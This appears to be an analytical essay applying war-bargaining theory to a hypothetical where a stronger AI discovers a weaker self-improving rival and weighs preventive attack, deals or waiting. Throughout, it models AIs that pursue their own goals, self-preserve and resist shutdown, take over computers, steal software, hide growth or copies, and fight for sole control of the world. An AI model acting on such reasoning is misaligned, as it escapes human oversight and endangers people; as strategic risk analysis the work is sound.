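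Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have also lagged behind the best models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open model available on each day since the start of the year had been an average of four months behind the best model of any kind. It counted an open model as having caught up with an earlier model if the earlier one was not significantly better. Requiring the open model to score strictly higher would have raised the average to six months. Between January 2023 and October 2025, the lag was about three months. The true gap may be larger than these estimates, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not always release their best systems.

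On this evidence, a lead of a few weeks is easily lost, but a lead of several months is fairly durable. An AI with a thousandth of its rival's computing power looks more like a distant follower than like one of the companies competing for first place. The comparison is limited, though, because Epoch AI's figures, and most of the evidence Cunningham and colleagues use, concern models that companies improved, largely with human researchers and growing budgets. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the stock of chips grows more than threefold a year. Nobody has comparable data on rival AI systems improving themselves.

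### What could put the weaker AI ahead?

For the weaker AI to overtake, something has to break the symmetry between the two. The most straightforward possibility is more computing power. Ord describes a model in which AI systems do all of the research. If *C* is computing power and *A* is the efficiency of the software, progress is

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*).

Here *δ* is the productivity of a single researcher, *λ* (at most 1) accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the opening case, the stronger AI has more computing power. If *λ* is 0.5, an AI with a thousandth of the chips progresses about 32 times more slowly at the same level of efficiency. The difference is much less than a thousandfold because a huge research effort duplicates much of its work, but the weaker AI still falls further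 behind.

The weaker AI might acquire more chips by earning money or by taking over other people's computers. If these let it progress twice as fast as its rival would at the same level, then in the earlier example it would overtake at *t* = 10 with *r* = 0.5 and at *t* = 1.39 with *r* = 1. With *r* = 2 it would never overtake, because it would need to progress more than four times as fast at the same level. Explosive growth therefore makes a lead harder to overturn with extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that resources also tend to go to whoever is ahead, since a company with more capable AI earns more and can buy more chips.

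A chance discovery could have the same effect in one step. At the start of the example, a discovery that multiplied the weaker AI's capability by more than four would put it ahead, and under the shared law it would then stay ahead. If *r* is 2, the discovery has to come early, because by *t* = 0.009 it would need to multiply capability by more than 31. If *r* is 0.5, the required factor falls over time.

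However, the stronger AI is looking for discoveries too. If each side's chance of finding a particular breakthrough first is proportional to its research effort, and the stronger AI's effort is 32 times greater, the weaker one has about a 3% chance. With thirty such rivals, the chance that one of them finds it first is about 48%. An AI that feared being overtaken by luck would have reason to worry about small rivals in general, but destroying the one it had found would remove only a small part of the danger.

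A discovery about how to do research could matter more than one that improves capability directly. Ord considers a case in which recursive self-improvement makes progress ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve of progress over time. If only the weaker AI achieved this, it could close a seven-month gap in a little over three weeks. Shorter rounds of improvement could also help the weaker AI. Suppose the stronger AI doubles its capability every six months with a large training run, while the weaker one gains 30% every month from small changes. The weaker AI grows almost fivefold in six months and would overtake a rival four times as capable within a year.

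A weak rival that is improving rapidly might not be able to keep that up. Ord observes that feedback loops in AI research take anywhere from decades, for a new way of manufacturing chips, to seconds, for changes to the software that surrounds a model. The shortest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI capable, so he expects their benefits to run out quickly if nothing else improves. A burst of rapid growth in a weak rival is therefore some evidence of danger, but stronger evidence if the rival is improving the underlying model.

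Copying is different because it brings the weaker AI up to its rival's level but no further. A thief can quickly steal software that the other side needed years to develop. In Ord's equation, theft raises *A* to the stronger AI's level and leaves *C* unchanged, so the stronger AI still has a thousand times as many chips to run the same software on. But the theft removes most of the lead that came from better algorithms, and a later discovery or a supply of chips could then put the thief in front. Even without theft, a weak AI could start from an open-weight model only some months behind the best closed ones.

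A weaker AI with its own goals would have to be careful about what it stole. If it replaced itself with a copy of the stronger AI's model, it might give control of its cluster to a system with the stronger AI's goals. Stealing training methods or research results would be safer, but the weaker AI would then have to do the training on its own small cluster.

The stronger AI might also stall. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of the development process than others, which could cause a growth spurt that stops when the remaining parts become a bottleneck. In one of their examples, two necessary processes have efficiencies *A*₁ and *A*₂, and the overall efficiency *A* follows from

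1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

Suppose AI can improve only the second process, and *A*₁ stays at 10 for both AIs. If the weaker AI has reached *A*₂ = 10 and the stronger one *A*₂ = 1,000, their overall efficiencies are 5 and 9.9. The stronger AI's hundredfold lead in the second process makes it only about twice as efficient overall. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

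If the stronger AI stalls, the weaker one can catch up, but to overtake it, the weaker AI must avoid whatever stopped its rival. Ord lists several kinds of ceiling, some of which may differ between AIs. An AI may reach the limits of its type of hardware, its basic approach to algorithms, or the system it started from. An AI built differently could continue past that point. A small rival with a different approach may therefore be a greater threat to the stronger AI than a larger one that has copied its approach.

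### A leader that chooses not to improve

The stronger AI might choose not to improve itself. Arguments about AI risk usually treat self-improvement as a convergent goal, like acquiring resources, but the law professor Peter Salib (2024) disputes this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. An AI that builds a more capable successor, or makes large changes to itself, risks producing a system with goals it did not intend, just as people do when they build an AI more capable than themselves. It cannot rely on reversing the change because, Salib argues, the successor would want to preserve its own goals. The original AI might try to stop just before its goals began to drift, but Salib doubts that it could do so unless it had learned to read and monitor the relevant parts of its own workings.

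If the stronger AI stops improving and the weaker one does not, the weaker one catches up after the delay shown in the table. With *r* = 1, a leader that stays at 100 loses its lead at *t* = 1.39. A leader that is seven months ahead can pause for seven months before it loses its lead. This is one of the few ways a weaker AI can overtake a stronger one without luck or extra resources, because it only has to be more willing to take risks. It may well be more willing, since an AI that expects a stronger rival to defeat it has less to lose by risking its goals.

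One safe way for the stronger AI to keep growing is to run the same software on more or faster chips, which makes it more powerful without changing its goals. It has the resources to do this on a scale that the weaker AI cannot match. This would extend its lead, though not indefinitely if the weaker AI's software kept improving.

Salib's argument depends on the order in which AIs gain abilities. In an interview for Lawfare, he said that recursive self-improvement is less dangerous if AI systems can understand its risks before they can do it. An AI that could improve itself first could do so many times before it saw any reason to stop. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because more intelligence helps with nearly anything they might want. More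 intelligence does have those benefits, but Salib's point is that the AI also has to consider what it might lose. His argument is weaker for an AI that can verify its successor's goals or does not mind if they change.

If Salib is right about the stronger AI, an attack becomes more attractive to it. When the leader dares not improve itself but its rival keeps improving, *P* is high, and destroying the rival would protect the leader's position without changing its goals. If he is also right about the weaker AI, *P* is low, because the weaker AI will hold back too. But in the opening case, the weaker AI is already producing better versions of itself. Either it has not seen the risk, or it accepts the risk, or it has found a way to make sure that its successors share its goals. A cautious leader badly needs such a method.

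## Why might no deal between the two AIs hold?

Suppose the weaker AI is on course to overtake the stronger one, because it has found a better way to improve or because its rival has stalled. The stronger AI could attack it or offer it a deal. A fight would waste chips, electricity and data that one of them could have used, and the weaker AI would surely rather give something up than lose everything. But the deal would have to keep holding once the weaker AI is no longer weak.

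### Why fighting is a puzzle

James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions, rational states can find a settlement that both prefer to a risky and damaging fight. The same should be true of two AIs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everything they compete for is worth 100. The weaker AI has a 5% chance of winning a fight today, and a fight destroys 30% of the value, whoever wins. The stronger AI can expect 0.95 × 70 = 66.5 from fighting, and the weaker one 0.05 × 70 = 3.5. Any division that gives the weaker AI between 3.5 and 33.5 is therefore better for both than fighting.

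Fearon concluded that essentially only two things can keep rational opponents from such a deal. The first is that each side has private information about its own strength and reason to exaggerate that strength. If the weaker AI believed it had a 50% chance of winning, it would hold out for at least 35. The stronger AI would still want 66.5, and the two demands add up to more than 100. The second is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even if both sides agree about the odds.

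Two AIs that each want sole control of the world may be unable to divide it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that both sides in such a dispute could still do better than war. War over an indivisible prize is in effect a lottery that destroys part of the prize, so the two AIs could instead hold a lottery with the same odds and no fighting. Suppose the stronger AI has a 95% chance of winning and the weaker AI has a 5% chance, and the prize is worth 100 intact but only 70 after a war. Both would prefer the lottery, because it gives each the same chance of winning a larger prize. However, the loser would then have to switch itself off, and nothing would make it do so. Powell therefore treats indivisible prizes as another commitment problem.

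### A promise the weaker AI cannot make

Now suppose the weaker AI's chance of winning grows from 5% in the current period to 60% from the next period on, and both AIs know this. The whole prize is worth 1 in each period, and both AIs value each period at 95% of the one before, so the prize is worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 in total. If they fight now, the winner permanently keeps the 70% of the prize that survives, so the stronger AI can expect 0.95 × 0.70 × 20 = 13.3 and the weaker one 0.7.

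A permanent split of 80% to 20% is worth 16 to the stronger AI and 4 to the weaker one. In the next period, however, the weaker AI could expect 0.60 × 0.70 × 20 = 8.4 from a fight, about twice what the deal gives it. It would demand new terms and refuse any that gave it less than 42% of the prize from then on.

The stronger AI can work this out in advance. Under peace, the most it can get is the whole prize in the current period, worth 1, and everything above the weaker AI's 8.4 afterwards. That remainder is worth 11.6 in the next period, or 11.02 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 12.02 to the stronger AI, while war is worth 13.3. As Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both sides would prefer a guarantee of restraint to a fight, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising side was dominant.

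The same steps give a general condition. Let *q* and *q*′ be the weaker AI's chance of winning now and in the next period, *d* the share of value that a fight destroys, and *δ* the weight that both AIs put on the next period. War is better for the stronger AI than any peace it can count on if

(1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)/(1 − *δ*) > 1 + *δ* × [1 − *q*′(1 − *d*)]/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying by 1 − *δ* and collecting terms gives

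**(1 − *d*)(*δq*′ − *q*) > *d*.**

With the numbers above, the left side is 0.70 × (0.95 × 0.60 − 0.05) = 0.364, which is more than 0.30, so war follows. The break-even value of *q*′ is about 0.50.

Powell states the condition more generally. War follows if the increase in what the rising side could secure by fighting, after discounting next period's amount, exceeds what the two sides together save by not fighting. In the example, the increase is 0.95 × 8.4 − 0.7 = 7.28, and the saving is 20 − 13.3 − 0.7 = 6. Dividing both by 20 gives 0.364 and 0.30, as before. For preventive war, Powell gives only the case in which the sides are so patient that *δ* is practically 1. War then follows if the rise in the chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − *d*, exceeds *d*, which matches the formula above with *δ* set to 1.

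Powell finds the same mechanism behind preemptive attacks. A side that chooses to talk gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which shifts power toward the opponent. If a fight destroys 30% of the value at stake and both sides are patient, talks are bound to fail when a side's chance of winning is more than about 43 percentage points higher if it strikes first than if it is struck first. The weaker AI doesn't pose this kind of threat on the day of discovery, but it might as it catches up.

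### How slow is slow enough?

Suppose the weaker AI's chance of winning still rises from 5% to 60%, but in ten equal steps of one period each. The left side of the condition is then never more than about 0.035, far below 0.30, so peace can hold. In one workable deal, the stronger AI keeps the whole prize for ten periods and the weaker AI then gets 42% of it permanently. This is worth about 15 to the stronger AI, compared with 13.3 from fighting at once. The weaker AI never gains by breaking the deal. After five periods, for example, fighting would be worth about 4.6 to it, while waiting for its share would be worth 6.5.

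Passing the test at each step is not enough to guarantee peace, however. If the rise takes four equal steps, the left side is at most about 0.09, yet the stronger AI should still attack, because it can look further ahead than one period. For a rise that takes *k* periods, the same reasoning gives

(1 − *d*)(*δᵏq*′ − *q*) > *d*.

The left side is 0.307 with four periods and 0.290 with five, so the rise has to take at least five periods. In general, this minimum depends heavily on how patient the AIs are.

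| Weight on the next period (*δ*) | Periods the rise must take for peace to be possible |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 23 |
| 0.999 | 227 |
| 1 | no number is enough |

Whether a deal holds depends on how long the weaker AI's rise takes relative to the AIs' patience. Dividing the same rise into smaller steps makes no difference. Weighting the future at 0.95 a year is about the same as weighting it at 0.999 a week, and in both cases the rise has to last a little over four years to avoid an attack. A weaker AI that went from 5% to 60% within a few months would provoke an attack even if it improved only a tiny amount each day. An AI that valued the distant future as much as the present would attack however slow the rise was, because only the size of the shift would matter to it.

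How much a fight would destroy matters at least as much. If it destroyed 40% of the value instead of 30%, the original one-period jump would not cause a war, since 0.60 × 0.52 = 0.312, which is less than 0.40. But in the opening case, the weaker AI has a thousandth of its rival's computing power and cannot hit back, so a fight today might destroy very little. If it destroyed 1%, a rise from 5% to just over 6% would rule out every deal. The destruction would then give the stronger AI little reason to hold back, though it might have other reasons, such as the risk of exposing itself.

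The weaker AI also has too little to offer upfront in exchange for not being attacked. Handing over its whole cluster would increase the stronger AI's computing power by about a tenth of one percent. Nearly all the compensation would have to come later, when the weaker AI had enough resources to provide it but was also strong enough to refuse.

### From humans and AI to two AIs

Powell's condition requires large, fast shifts in power. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) call economic shifts of that kind "exceedingly rare" among states. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein expects such shifts to be much more common once AI systems have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He uses the bargaining model to argue that three causes of war would be unusually strong in a conflict between these systems and humanity.

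One reason a deal might not hold is the expected shift in power between the two AIs. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI to gain on humanity: more data and computing power make AI systems predictably better, they sometimes acquire abilities suddenly, and they may come to improve themselves. None of these applies to the human brain. But two AIs can both benefit from them, so these factors alone do not favour the weaker one.

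Sudden gains in ability are the part of this argument that transfers best, because a jump gives the two sides no time to adjust their terms. Goldstein cites language models that suddenly improved on various benchmarks when trained with more computing power. But he also notes that there is no obvious way to convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory. A model that suddenly learns arithmetic may be hardly more dangerous than before. If fighting destroys 30% of the value at stake, a jump would have to raise the weaker AI's chance of winning by 43 percentage points to rule out every deal between two very patient AIs.

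Goldstein's second cause is disagreement about who would win. Humans and an AI might disagree because AI capabilities are hard to measure, a war between them would have no precedent, and people might assume that an AI could never be a serious opponent. Two AIs would probably not make that last assumption, and they might analyse evidence in similar ways, especially if their developers trained them on similar data. But neither would have a record of past wars to consult, and each would have a reason to bluff. The weaker AI might exaggerate its present strength to deter an attack, or hide its growth so that the stronger AI saw no reason to attack.

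The third cause is a lack of what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, conspicuous places to stop that both sides recognise without discussing them. A coastline can limit a war because crossing the water is an unmistakable step. Goldstein worries that humans and AI would have few such limits in common, since an AI may have no cities, territory or civilians. Each side would keep a war limited only if it expected the other to do the same. Two AIs are more alike, so they might settle on leaving each other's power supply alone, or on each keeping the data centres it already has. That could limit a war between equals, but it would do little to protect a weaker AI whose rival wanted to eliminate it before it grew.

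Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems roughly as powerful as humanity. He says that strategic models don't apply when one side is vastly stronger, as when a person steps on an anthill, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. The opening case is close to that extreme on the day of discovery. The bargaining model is still useful there because the weaker AI can bargain over its future strength, but Goldstein's general presumption in favour of peace carries little weight when the stronger AI has so little to lose from a fight.

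### Could the weaker AI trade away its power?

So far, the two AIs have bargained over the prize and treated their strength as given. Chadefaux (2011) objects in *Bargaining over power* that states often bargain over strength itself. In the eighteenth century, the minister Choiseul kept the French navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five powers, and carrying it out involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

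Chadefaux adds this kind of bargaining to the standard model. In each period, an offer covers both the disputed territory and the military resources that decide who would win a war. If the rising side hands over enough of its resources today, it will be too weak tomorrow to demand better terms, so its promise becomes believable. He proves that power shifts then never lead to war, however large or fast they are. In the earlier example, the weaker AI would have to give up only enough of its growth to bring its future chance of winning down from 60% to below about 50%.

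This result requires that the two sides can set their relative power at any level. Chadefaux considers the objection that knowledge, training and experience can't be given away. He replies that they mostly multiply the effect of material resources, so a side with excellent knowledge can still weaken itself by giving up material. He suggests a formula in which power is the product of knowledge and material resources, each raised to some exponent. If the exponents are equal, an AI whose software becomes a hundred times better can keep its power constant by giving up 99% of its chips. An AI with 500 chips would be left with five, and after another hundredfold improvement it would have to run on a twentieth of a chip. A small AI that is improving quickly would therefore soon have to effectively shut down to keep the peace on these terms.

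Another possible deal is for the weaker AI to share its software improvements. It would still have each improvement after sharing it, but if it shared each one immediately, both AIs would run equally good software and the stronger one would still have a thousand times as many chips, so the power shift would not happen. However, the weaker AI would have to disclose everything that mattered, including the discoveries it would most like to keep, and an improvement that suited its own design might be useless to its rival. The weaker AI would also need some protection afterwards, because the stronger AI would have less reason to let it survive after learning all it wanted to know.

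In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) examines the case in which the disputed objects are themselves a source of strength. Two states repeatedly divide territory, and the territory each holds in one period determines its chance of winning a war in the next, so a state that makes a concession weakens its future bargaining position. Fearon proves that the prospect of a long series of demands still does not lead the state to fight at once, provided that small changes in territory cause only small changes in the odds of winning. This is because the side making demands can always find one small enough that its opponent would just as soon accept it as fight.

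In this model, the smaller state can be eliminated even without a war. If a little more territory greatly improves a state's chance of winning, which Fearon calls offence dominance, the larger state gradually takes territory until the smaller one has little or none left. If extra territory makes less difference, the two settle into a rough balance. If a few more chips similarly gave an AI a much better chance of winning, the weaker AI might lose its cluster a few processors at a time, without ever reaching a point where resistance was worthwhile. For an AI with its own goals, that would be little better than losing to an attack.

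Fearon's model also differs from the opening case because its states grow stronger only when an opponent concedes something, so the opponent controls the pace. A self-improving AI grows without any concession. Some sources of power also arrive in sudden jumps. Fearon gives the example of a mountain range or river that brings a military advantage to whoever controls the far side, and Chadefaux adds a state's first nuclear weapon. In Fearon's version, even a small jump can cause a war if both sides are patient enough. Powell shows that this result depends on treating the losses from war as a fixed amount, which becomes trivial next to an endless future. If war instead destroys a share *d* of everything, a jump must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*) to make war certain. That is 43 percentage points when *d* is 30%, but only about one when *d* is 1%.

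According to Chadefaux, a deal over power can also fail if the rising side cares less about the future than its opponent, because it won't give up much now for peace later. Short-sightedness makes the weaker AI less willing to make concessions, though it also makes the stronger AI less inclined to attack.

The other obstacle is third parties, because a state that disarms to reassure one neighbour also becomes weaker against the rest. If the weaker AI gave most of its chips to the stronger AI that had discovered it, then a third AI or the people looking for the weaker AI might find it easier to shut down. Chadefaux shows in a simple model with three states that this weakness against third parties can make war rational even when the states are free to bargain over power. He leaves alliances out of the model, so it doesn't show what would happen if the weaker AI could ask for protection in return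 for its chips.

### Limits on growth and a stake in the rival

The weaker AI could agree to grow more slowly instead of handing over what it has. Goldstein recommends a cap on AI improvement to reduce the risk of war between AI and humanity, but he is pessimistic about the two sides negotiating one. He argues that there is no obvious compromise, because any permission to self-improve a little is also permission to shift power a little. But under Powell's condition, a small shift does not rule out a deal as long as fighting would cause large enough losses, and Goldstein himself cites Fearon's finding that rational opponents can often adjust to gradual change. The cap would have to be much tighter if an attack would cause few losses.

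A limit on growth is much easier to enforce than a promise to share the prize later, because the weaker AI has to keep its word while it is still weak. If it breaks the limit and the stronger AI notices promptly, the stronger AI can still win. But if the weaker AI could go from a harmless level to a 60% chance of winning before anyone noticed, the limit would be no better than the promise. The weaker AI must therefore accept inspection and have no way of growing in secret. It also has to give up some of what it wants, because the intelligence that would help it win a war also helps it pursue its goals in peace. Chadefaux makes this point about states, saying that China might not slow its economic growth simply to reassure its neighbours.

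Inspection and defence also use up some of the stronger AI's resources in every period. Powell describes a separate route to war, in which deterring an opponent forever takes more resources than trying to eliminate it. Suppose the weaker AI isn't growing, but guarding against it uses up a share *g* of everything each period, and winning a war would end the need for this. War is then the better choice if *g* is greater than *d*, the share of the value that fighting would destroy. If fighting would destroy 30% of the value, guarding would have to use up more than 30% of everything each period to justify war, but if fighting would destroy only 1%, slightly more than 1% would be enough.

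A lasting stake in the weaker AI's growth, such as 60% of its future earnings, would not be enough to make a deal hold. It would give the stronger AI a reason to welcome its rival's growth, but the weaker AI could stop paying once it was likely to win the resulting fight. The stake helps only if it reduces the weaker AI's chance of winning after it breaks the deal, or makes a fight more damaging. For example, if the stronger AI controlled part of the electricity its rival needed, the weaker AI might have a 40% chance of winning after a breach instead of 60%. The left side of Powell's condition would then fall from 0.364 to 0.231, and peace would again be possible.

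The closest historical example in Chadefaux's paper is the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four other countries founded in 1951 to put the two industries most important for making war under a common authority. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister who proposed it, wanted to make war "not only unthinkable but materially impossible". The Community let Germany grow, whereas the treaty after the First World War had tried to hold it back. The authority had no troops to enforce its decisions, but it could monitor production and impose fines, so the other members would have early warning if a country began to break the rules. An equivalent for two AIs would be a pool of chips or power stations that neither could run alone. In AI Futures Project's fictional scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-1 make themselves interdependent in much this way.

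A stake of this kind would give the stronger AI control over the weaker AI's power supply, which is close to giving it an off-switch. Goldstein warns that a bargain over an off-switch is itself a bargain over a power shift. The stronger AI could use its control to extort more and more from its rival, or to turn it off. Chadefaux notes a similar danger for states, where a rising state that gives up too much becomes the one that needs a guarantee.

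Even so, the weaker AI has little to lose by accepting. In the earlier example, it can expect only 0.7 out of 20 if it refuses and the stronger AI attacks. A deal that let it survive with 10% of the prize would be worth 2. Even with a 50% chance that the stronger AI would cheat at once and leave it with nothing, the deal would be worth 1, which is still more than 0.7. But the weaker AI needs a reason to think that cheating is not certain. It would have one if the stronger AI benefited from the weaker AI's continued research and could not do that research itself.

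### Can an AI bind what it will become?

All these arrangements try to work around the weaker AI's inability to bind its stronger future self. The assumption that it can't do so comes from international politics, where no court can hold a powerful state to its word, and it may not hold for AIs. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between advanced AI systems, assumes that AIs could make credible commitments that humans cannot.

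In the model, two agents, Alice and Bob, bargain over a resource in two phases. In the first phase, each can restrict how it will bargain later, find out what the other has committed to, or prepare, for example by developing better ways to make commitments. An agent can restrict itself in stages and hand its remaining decisions to a successor. The phase ends when each agent knows exactly which procedure, which DiGiovanni calls a program, the other will follow. In the second phase, the programs exchange demands and specify what each agent will do if they fail to agree. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. If the demands are incompatible, for example because Alice is locked into demanding 50% and Bob 70%, each agent carries out its stated alternative, which may be to leave the resource alone or to fight.

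Programs can react to each other. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. Similarly, the weaker AI in the opening case could commit to accepting 20% of the prize forever as long as the stronger AI doesn't attack, and to fighting with everything it has if the stronger AI does. If that promise held, the 80% to 20% split from the earlier example would be worth 16 to the stronger AI, which would then have no reason to attack preventively.

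DiGiovanni's model does not show that the weaker AI could make this promise. It assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither agent has private information, and it includes no power shifts. It does not assume that the agents can read each other's source code, although inspecting each other's code is one way they might make commitments believable. In Powell's account, the two sides cannot commit credibly, so the model is best read as describing bargaining after the agents have solved that problem.

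Bargaining might fail even if the AIs can make binding commitments. DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents correctly predict each other's commitments or reach an equilibrium, where each responds as well as it can to the other. In an older example from Schelling, included in Baliga and Sjöström's survey, two people haggle by post, and each signs a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives. If the offers conflict, there is no sale. An AI that could bind itself instantly might be tempted to do so before its rival. A weaker AI that had locked in a demand for 40% would be in serious trouble if the stronger one had just committed to giving up no more than 10%.

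A self-improving AI's commitment also has to survive its improvements. Chadefaux notes that a state's promise to reduce its power may be worth little if its next leader might reject the policy. In the opening case, the weaker AI repeatedly replaces itself with a better version, so the system strong enough to break the agreement will not be the one that made it. The first version would have to make its successors want to honour the agreement, or make them unable to break it, and then convince a suspicious rival that it had succeeded. If Salib is right that AIs may be unable to control what their successors want, even an honest weaker AI might be unable to make a promise that it was confident would be kept.

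DiGiovanni counts changes to an agent's values as commitments, and his examples of what AIs might bargain over include the written specification of a jointly trained successor. This suggests a more radical deal, in which the two AIs merge their goals and replace themselves with one system that pursues both. The new system would have no stronger partner to renegotiate with later. In the numerical example, both AIs would prefer the merger to a fight today if the successor devoted between 3.5% and 33.5% of its resources to the weaker AI's goals. The weaker AI could hope for more if it could grow in peace, but the stronger AI would attack first.

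The two AIs would have to specify their joint successor's goals carefully. If each AI wants as much as possible of one thing, a successor that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of the two goals may spend everything on whichever gives the higher return per chip. Reserving a fixed share of resources for each goal avoids this. The successor would also have to keep following this rule as it improved itself, so merging would end the conflict between the two systems but leave the problem of keeping goals stable.

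To merge with its rival, the weaker AI would have to accept a permanent minority share in their successor and give up its separate existence. An AI that cares only about what happens in the world might accept this, since 10% of a powerful system could do far more for its goals than all of a small cluster. An AI that also wants to preserve itself would object strongly. Both would need to check that the training had produced the goals they agreed on, and the weaker AI would be at a disadvantage if the training ran on its rival's chips. They would then have to shut down the originals. If the weaker AI kept a hidden copy that kept improving, the successor would face the same kind of rival that the merger was meant to remove.

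## When is it better to strike on discovery than to watch and wait?

If no deal would hold, the stronger AI may conclude that it will have to attack its rival eventually, but it could still have reason to wait. In Powell's condition, both sides know when the power shift will come, whereas an AI that has just found a rival usually doesn't. The rival's research might stall next month, which would make an attack today a waste, or the rival might improve so much by next week that an attack could no longer succeed. Striking on discovery makes sense only if the risk of losing the chance to attack outweighs everything the stronger AI could gain by watching a little longer.

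### What one more period of watching is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stronger AI loses 10 if it strikes and 100 if the weaker AI overtakes it. In each period, the weaker AI has a 5% chance of suddenly becoming too capable for a strike to stop and a 5% chance of failing for good, perhaps because it can no longer pay for electricity or damages its own software. Otherwise nothing changes, and the stronger AI can still strike for the same loss of 10.

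Striking now costs 10. If the stronger AI waits for one period and has no way of seeing a jump in time, its expected cost is

0.05 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.90 × 10 = 14,

so it should strike now. But if it sees 95% of jumps early enough to strike before they are complete, most jumps cost it only 10. Waiting then costs

0.05 × (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100) + 0.90 × 10 = 9.7,

so it should wait. The two choices are equally good when it catches about 89% of jumps.

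To see what drives this result, let *K* be the cost of a strike, *L* the loss from being overtaken, *j* and *f* the chances of a jump and of a failure, and *v* the share of jumps that the stronger AI sees in time. Waiting is better if

***j* × (1 − *v*) × (*L* − *K*) < *f* × *K*.**

The left side is the expected extra loss from jumps the stronger AI misses. The right side is the expected saving from strikes it never has to make. If rivals never failed on their own, the right side would be zero, and even a tiny chance of missing a jump would favour striking at once, unless the AI valued delay for its own sake.

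Learning that a rival is harmless makes a strike unnecessary, just as the rival's failure does. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the next period will show that the weaker AI has hit a permanent ceiling. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.05 × 100 + 0.45 × 10 = 9.5, which is less than the loss of 10 from striking immediately, even if the stronger AI can't see any jumps coming. Striking on discovery therefore gives up information when it is most valuable and easiest to get, because that is when the stronger AI knows least about its rival.

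*v* depends as much on how fast the stronger AI can strike as on how well it can watch its rival. If a jump takes an hour and a strike takes a day to prepare, *v* is zero however closely the stronger AI is watching. In the dark forest argument, the idea of a technological explosion amounts to the claim that *v* is close to zero. A stronger AI could raise *v* by preparing a strike in advance and holding it ready, which has drawbacks, but much smaller ones than carrying out the strike.

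Waiting is also less attractive if a strike becomes more costly over time. When *v* is 95%, the stronger AI should strike now if waiting would raise the cost of a strike by more than about 3% per period. A weaker AI could easily raise the cost that much by steadily copying itself to new machines.

One reason to wait is that a rival may be useful while it grows. *Useful ignorance* (Haynes 2019) models a declining state that does not know whether a rising one is hostile. A hostile rising state has reason to hide its aims, but to do so it must cooperate, which benefits the declining state immediately. If the weaker AI's cooperation were worth 1 per period to the stronger AI, for example because it shared some of its discoveries, the stronger AI would need to catch only 67% of jumps to make waiting worthwhile. This benefit lasts only while the rival is pretending, and one that improves very fast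 may not need to pretend for long.

The stronger AI could also hold its rival back without destroying it, for instance by outbidding it for chips. *Hedging for Better Bets* finds that limited containment gives a rising state less reason to fake cooperation, which makes cooperation better evidence of good intentions. In that model, preventive war is rational only when the declining side knows that the riser's goals conflict with its own. That condition may well hold between two AIs with different goals, but even then containment delays the threat. If it halved the chance of a jump without using up any resources, the break-even detection rate would fall from 89% to 78%. If halving the chance used up 0.2 per period, the rate would fall only to 87%.

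### Watching a rival in stages

So far, we have assumed that the weaker AI is equally likely to jump in every period. Real projects tend to pass through stages, and an observer has to guess which stage a project has reached. Bas and Coe (2016) study this problem in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, where one state tries to build a nuclear bomb while another watches.

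In the simplest version of Bas and Coe's model, the bomb programme has one stage. It succeeds with the same probability in each period, and a failed attempt leaves the builder where it was. Bas and Coe prove that, without a deal, the watcher then attacks either at once or never, because its situation stays the same until the programme succeeds. Likewise, in the invented example above, if watching for one period is better than striking, it stays better until the weaker AI jumps or fails. If 95% of jumps are visible in time, watching indefinitely has an expected loss of 7.25, against 10 for a strike.

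If the builder must complete a first stage before it can finish a bomb in a second, the watcher has a reason to attack later. In each period, the watcher either receives a signal that reveals the current stage or learns nothing. A watcher that would fight to stop a programme in its second stage attacks as soon as it sees that stage. A signal that the programme is still in its first stage reassures it completely for the moment. Each period without a signal makes it a little more worried, and after enough of them it may attack on suspicion alone.

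How worried should it be? Let *ε* be the chance per period of completing the first stage and *λ* the chance of completing the second. After *n* periods without a signal, the probability that the programme is in its second stage is

*S*/(1 + *S*), where *S* = *ε*(*α* + *α*² + … + *α*ⁿ) and *α* = (1 − *λ*)/(1 − *ε*).

With invented values of *ε* = 0.1 and *λ* = 0.2, the probability that the programme is in its second stage is 8% after one silent period, 26% after five and 36% after ten. It never exceeds 44%, because Bas and Coe assume that everyone learns at once when the builder gets a bomb, and a programme that had been in its second stage for long would probably have produced one by now. A watcher willing to attack at a probability of 30% would do so after seven silent periods, when there is still a 69% chance that the programme is in its first stage. A watcher that required 50% would never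 attack on silence alone.

For a self-improving AI, the first stage might be tuning the software around a fixed model, and the second might be training better models by itself. This comparison has a serious weakness, because a weaker AI that had overtaken its rival might hide it, and continued silence would then not be reassuring. With *ε* = 0.1, the chance that the weaker AI had left the first stage would then be 65% after ten silent periods and would keep rising towards 100%.

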